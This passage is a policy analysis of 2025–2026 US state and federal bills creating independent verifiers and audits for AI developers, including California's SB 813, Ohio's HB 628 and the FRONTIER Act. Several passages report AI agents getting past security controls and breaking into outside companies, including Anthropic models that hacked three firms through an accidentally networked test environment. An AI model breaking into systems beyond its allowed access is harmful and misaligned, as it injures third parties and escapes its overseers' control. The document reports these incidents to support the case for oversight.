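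McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The fleet company would have lost its protection entirely, and the pedestrian's family could have sued it for ignoring the faults. The family could also have sued the developer, but would have had to rebut the presumption with admissible evidence, such as evidence that proper testing would have revealed the faults. In an ordinary negligence case the family already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption would have helped the developer much less than the original defense.

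Other amendments required the Attorney General to write conflict-of-interest rules for MROs, including rules on disclosing their donors and income from certification. In the March version, an MRO would have audited its own independence and reported the result.

Those rules also mattered for Fathom, the bill's sponsor, which the committee's analysis described as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO". According to the staff, Fathom estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify. The three civil society groups doubted that anyone except perhaps Fathom could meet the requirements, and the bill obliged the Attorney General to designate at least one MRO.

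If the staff's account is right, Fathom was promoting a law that could have given it a valuable place in a very small market. Its promise to refuse corporate donations would not have ruled out fees from the companies it certified. It is unclear whether Fathom disputed the account or still wants such a role.

### The commission and the end of the presumption

By January 2026, the bill had renamed MROs as IVOs and transferred the Attorney General's role to a new state body. AI Law Wiki's *News California SB 813 AI Safety Commission 2026* (2026) describes a California AI Standards and Safety Commission within the Government Operations Agency. The commission would designate IVOs and work with state agencies that bought or used AI.

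In June, McNerney moved the commission to the Business and Consumer Services Agency and told it to develop two tiers of standards. A "minimum compliance standard" would test whether a system met state legal requirements, and an "advanced safety standard" whether it went well beyond them. Any qualified auditor could do the first kind of check, and IVOs would specialize in the second. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis dated July 1, called IVOs "super-auditors".

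McNerney had removed the presumption by then, at some point between the April 2025 hearing and the June 16, 2026 version. The July analysis doesn't include a reason, but the most likely one is opposition to the shield. None of the consumer and civil society groups that had opposed it in 2025 appears in the July list of opponents. The supporters now included Children Now, Oakland Privacy and Mothers Against Media Addiction. They also included the audit firm Eticas, a Fathom partner, and Meridian, Fathom's lobbying arm, so the list overstates how many independent organizations backed the bill.

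It had also become harder to argue that developers needed immunity before they would accept outside testing. The committee quoted a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of powerful models by qualified third parties.

The bill had also become a possible first step toward mandatory AI audits. California legislators had repeatedly tried to require independent audits, but the requirement had never become law. An earlier version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year. Industry groups argued that AI auditing barely existed and had no settled standards or professional rules. The committee's staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and how. SB 813 could supply that framework, and later laws could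 then require the audits.

The Chamber of Commerce opposed the June version unless McNerney amended it. It argued that the commission's seven members could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the commission's standards would be advisory or binding, and whether they would have to go through the state's normal rulemaking process, with public comment and court review. TechNet said the bill would worsen a patchwork of state schemes.

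The committee made smaller changes. Encode, an AI policy group, objected that the governor would appoint most of the commission, so McNerney agreed to give one appointment to the Speaker of the Assembly and another to the Senate Rules Committee. The changes also included a clause, which later became law, that made an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The June version provided only that failing to meet a standard would not in itself create liability, though the developer in the pedestrian case could still have offered its audit as evidence under the ordinary rules.

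The legislature removed the commission from the bill between July 1 and August 30. Its reasons are unclear, but the Chamber's criticism probably contributed. In response to that criticism, the committee's staff had suggested making the commission more fully part of an existing agency. The final law goes further and gives the commission's work directly to an existing agency.

The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill 31 to 7. The Assembly passed the final version 67 to 6, and the Senate approved it 37 to 0 on August 30. Most of the bill's opponents had dropped their opposition as amendments removed the provisions they disliked.

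### The law as signed

The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to publish criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as misleading reports or weak cybersecurity.

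An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result. This bars a developer from paying extra for a favorable assessment, but an IVO could still be lenient to keep the developer's business.

Several provisions address objections raised in 2025. The agency must consider existing national and international standards and align its criteria with them where practicable, as TechNet had wanted. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This gives the industry a say in the criteria, though it has no formal role inside the IVOs.

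The law leaves out much of Fathom's original plan. The state sets no safety outcomes that AI products must achieve, and the law creates no certificate for products that pass. It explicitly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding, but not on what it found in the systems it assessed, so the public may learn very little about the products.

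In the pedestrian case, the family could now sue both companies for negligence. The developer could cite an audit as evidence of care if the auditor had followed a standard identified under the law. The family could respond with evidence of the faults. The audit would do little to help the fleet company's defense, because the auditor would have checked the software, not the company's decision to keep using cars with known faults. If the audit had recorded those faults, it might even help the family.

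This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already do. The clause may make judges more willing to admit audits as evidence, but it gives developers little they didn't already have.

### AB 1405 and the registry of auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the committee that examined SB 813 in July, and she and McNerney had announced that their bills would work together. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes the 2025 version of the bill, which required the Government Operations Agency to let AI auditors enroll on its website by January 1, 2027, and to let people report misconduct by enrolled auditors.

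The final version is stricter but takes effect later. The agency must set up the registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date only a registered person may carry out a covered AI audit, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Under both laws, a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law.

AB 1405 therefore restricts who may do this work, while SB 813 offers an optional designation for expertise in assessing risk. An auditor can check a company's compliance without being an IVO, so the designation has limited value unless customers or courts ask for it or later laws require it.

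The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would create a separate California system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both and urged Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements based on what AI systems can do.

### Newsom's order and the November roadmap

On September 18, nine days after signing the bills, Newsom ordered the agency to work faster. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets a deadline of May 1, 2027, for the IVO criteria, eight months earlier than the law does. It also brings the main work on the auditor registry forward to December 1, 2027. Newsom cited recent cases in which AI agents had defeated security controls and hacked other companies.

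Newsom also asked for recommendations on changing the law to make independent verification compulsory for large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models and exceed a revenue threshold. An executive order cannot impose such duties on companies. Officials were to consider whether these companies should have IVOs working inside their laboratories and checking their safety reports. They were also to examine a "kill switch" for dangerous models, with an IVO regularly verifying that it worked.

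The state published the recommendations on November 18. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they call for the state to set baseline safety standards and for independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

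This plan is closer to Hadfield's regulatory market than SB 813 is, because government would set the goals and companies would have to accept outside checks. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on it. The state's announcement lists her academic posts but not her role as senior adviser to Fathom. Freedman publicly congratulated her and called the report "a full-throated endorsement of IVOs". She was obviously worth consulting for her expertise, but the state should have disclosed the connection, since the recommendations would greatly increase demand for the organizations Fathom promotes.

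Whether they become law depends mainly on the next governor and legislature. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on safety standards and independent verification. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on December 1 that McNerney has proposed a new bill that would set standards and require safety evaluations. Newsom said the same day that he would issue another order the following week so agencies could prepare for such laws before they pass.

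The recommendations do not specify who would choose and pay the IVOs. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI noted this in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favorable reactions, and found it encouraging that the report left the decision to the legislature. Under SB 813, the developer can both choose and pay its IVO.

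## Independent verification in other states and in Congress

Using IVOs is voluntary under California's law, but legislators elsewhere disagree about whether it should be. Ohio's HB 628 and a pilot program in Connecticut are also voluntary and offer companies help in court. Illinois has made outside audits compulsory for the largest developers. Two proposals in Congress, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, would make such audits compulsory nationwide, using licensed IVOs.

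| | Compulsory? | Who licenses verifiers | Legal effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio HB 628 | No | Attorney General | Presumption against liability | In House committee (May 2026) |
| Connecticut pilot | No | Department of Consumer Protection | Evidence in private lawsuits | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Nobody | Fulfills a legal duty | Law |
| Great American AI Act | Yes, every six months | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Immunity for the verifier | Discussion draft (June 2026) |
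| FRONTIER Act | Yes, at least every six months for the biggest developers | Department of Commerce | Immunity for the verifier | In House committee (September 2026) |

### Ohio's liability shield

Ohio Representative Ty Mathews introduced HB 628 in December 2025. *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), a summary for legislators, describes a system much like California's first one. An applicant for a license would give the Attorney General a plan defining the risks it would check, the acceptable level of each and how it would measure them. An IVO could change its methods as soon as it notified the Attorney General, who would have six months to object. That would let verifiers keep up with the technology, but a bad change could stay in force for months.

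A developer would have to tell its IVO about newly detected risks and cooperate with monitoring, or lose its verification. IVOs would pay license fees to cover the state's costs. The bill has no rule on who pays for the assessments, so developers would presumably choose and pay their own verifiers. The public would see a list of verified products and redacted annual reports, but would see results only in combined form.

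The legal benefit is a presumption against liability for injuries and property damage arising from a risk the IVO had checked. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, an injured person could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the defendant's misconduct caused the injury. The bill's list of misconduct includes recklessness, misleading the IVO and ignoring its corrective actions, but not ordinary carelessness.

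Ohio's presumption would protect anyone sued over a verified product, including the fleet company in California's pedestrian case. The family might be able to prove recklessness if the company knew its cars had serious faults, but would probably lose if the company had merely failed to check for them. This makes the presumption closer to SB 813's original shield than to the weaker presumption McNerney later accepted.

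Five witnesses supported the bill at a hearing on March 11, 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. They included Lauren Wilson of Fathom and two of Fathom's advisers, Hadfield and Gregory Allen. The witness list gives Hadfield's university and Allen's research center but not their roles at Fathom. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce also testified in favor, unlike its counterpart in California. The bill was still in committee in May, according to the Ohio House, and will lapse if it does not pass before the legislative session ends at the end of the year.

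### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Connecticut's SB 5 became law on May 27, 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law*. The law included an IVO pilot, which legislators then replaced with a substantially similar one in HB 5222, according to a summary from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers, and a research institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the program.

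It is unclear what the verifiers will check. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) describes the aim as compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. Fathom describes it as verification against standards for reducing risk and preventing harm, which could cover dangers that no existing law addresses. Fathom also says a verified company would gain "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. That benefit sounds closer to SB 813's final clause on audits than to Ohio's presumption.

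Fathom campaigned for the IVO model and welcomed the pilot, but in its announcement it credited Senator James Maroney with championing the provision and described no part of its own in drafting it. Connecticut has only authorized a trial, and the university has yet to find out whether the model works, so Freedman's description of the pilot as "the proof of concept the country has been waiting for" is premature.

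Fathom also counts Virginia as the first state to advance its model. Early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have created a licensing system, but the version that became law only orders a study, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From January 1, 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year. The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

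Careless developers cannot opt out of this scheme. But each developer still chooses its auditor, and auditors are not licensed, so a lenient one risks only its reputation.

The audit is also narrow. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it covers compliance with the law's requirements for a safety framework, the document in which a developer describes how it manages catastrophic risks. An auditor can confirm that a company has followed its framework without deciding whether the framework is good enough. It is unclear what part, if any, Fathom played in the Illinois law.

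### The federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The IVO would check whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate.

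The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, would issue the licenses. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from IVOs and developers. CAISI could also pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows, which would help it judge the verifiers' work.

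Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft, according to *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026). On July 23, the draft's sponsors turned one part of it into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) names six sponsors, three from each party.

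The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set two levels of scrutiny, based on a developer's finances over the previous three years. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need a yearly audit of compliance with its own framework, much as in Illinois. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed IVO to assess whether its precautions were adequate, including for models it used only internally.

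The bill deals with several weaknesses that the Hugging Face inquiry exposed. An IVO would have a legal right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to report any important limit on its access. It would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first. The developer would publish a redacted version, and officials could challenge excessive redactions. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment to test an IVO's findings.

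The bill also gives IVOs a good reason to report problems. An IVO would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. Still, the developer would choose its IVO, and the bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the Commerce Department.

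The definition of "adequate" is the weakest part of the bill. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. For example, a model might offer $100 billion in benefits and have a 5% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, so on a literal reading the developer could pass without reducing the risk further. The people who would suffer the disaster might receive few of the benefits.

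An IVO would also have to estimate those numbers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that an IVO's tests may be unreliable and that there is little agreement about the main risks. Two honest IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The liability shield in the FRONTIER Act protects the verifier, not the developer. Nobody could sue an IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The shield is defensible because one disaster could bankrupt any verifier, so few organizations would otherwise take the work. But a merely careless IVO would have little to fear except losing its license.

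Fathom welcomed the bill but asked for one main change, which was to give government more ways to make companies fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. This criticism is fair because the bill would give a developer 14 days to respond to an IVO's recommendations but does not clearly oblige it to carry them out.

Fathom says it developed and championed the IVO model, and the federal bill's wording supports a claim that it influenced the legislation. Four of the bill's grounds for revoking a license closely match those in Ohio's HB 628, including methods that the "evolution of technology" has made obsolete. Both bills probably draw on the earlier SB 813, which Fathom sponsored. The match is better evidence of Fathom's influence than a press release, but it does not show who drafted the federal text.

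The bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

### Conflicts between state schemes

TechNet objected that SB 813 would worsen a patchwork of state rules, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors in Congress now use the same objection to argue for a single national standard. The patchwork is less serious than it sounds for developers' basic duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that the Illinois law closely follows California's and New York's in its definitions, thresholds and structure. Voluntary schemes also cannot impose conflicting requirements on developers, because developers can decline to join them.

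The objection is stronger for verifiers. California and Connecticut will each decide who qualifies as an IVO, and Ohio would add a third process. An IVO might need a license in every state, and the same assessment could create a presumption in Ohio but count only as evidence in Connecticut. Repeated applications would waste the time of the few assessors available. The mildest remedy is reciprocity with other states, which Connecticut will consider when it evaluates its pilot.

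Congress could instead override state law. The June draft would have blocked for three years any state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that development is hard to separate from use, because a law on chatbots might require a company to change how it trains its model.

The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. The federal annual audit would probably replace the one in Illinois, but little would be lost because the two are similar. The Act would more seriously limit states that want to go further, such as California, where Newsom's advisers have recommended mandatory verification. Connecticut's pilot and SB 813 would probably survive because neither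 requires developers to seek verification.

### AI companies and rival designs

Fathom argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are converging on independent verification. This is partly true, but the agreement is limited. Fathom's article making the claim still describes an opt-in system, while Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI have called for mandatory rules. Fathom has since welcomed a federal bill with compulsory requirements, however.

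Support for outside testing also does not settle who picks the verifier, who pays it, or whether an unfavorable report can stop a release. Developers have the most to lose on these questions, and Fathom concedes that how to design verification is the harder debate.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) answers the first two by proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each company. In the paper, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so private auditors are needed to provide neutral technical judgment. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body and could come under the same political pressure.

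Their fee system is opt-in, whereas the FRONTIER Act would bind the biggest developers but let them choose their IVO. Congress could close both gaps by making verification compulsory and having the clearinghouse assign each developer's IVO.

AVERI, which Fathom helps fund, has focused on how much an audit can prove. It proposes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Customers and courts would learn more from a stated level than from a simple pass, and legislators could require a higher level for more dangerous models.

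### Fathom's national campaign

In October 2026, Fathom launched its Executive Council of former governors, national security leaders and AI experts to promote independent oversight (Fathom, 2026). Its membership suits a campaign that now needs votes from both parties in Congress.

In August, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) urged support for the FRONTIER Act in a Fortune commentary, *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. The article identifies Freedman as Fathom's chief executive but, like Fathom's announcement on Connecticut, does not mention that Hadfield advises Fathom.

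The article's best evidence is an incident at Anthropic. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody noticed the break-ins at the time, so a duty to report incidents would not have helped. An IVO with continuing access to the records might have found the break-ins sooner.

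Freedman and Hadfield are less convincing when they write that technical talent is not the missing piece. They say METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the major audit firms have much of the necessary expertise, but acknowledge that most experts in frontier AI safety work inside the companies that build the models. The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage. Its IVO requirement would begin no earlier than a year after the government licensed the first IVO able to take on a client, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs.
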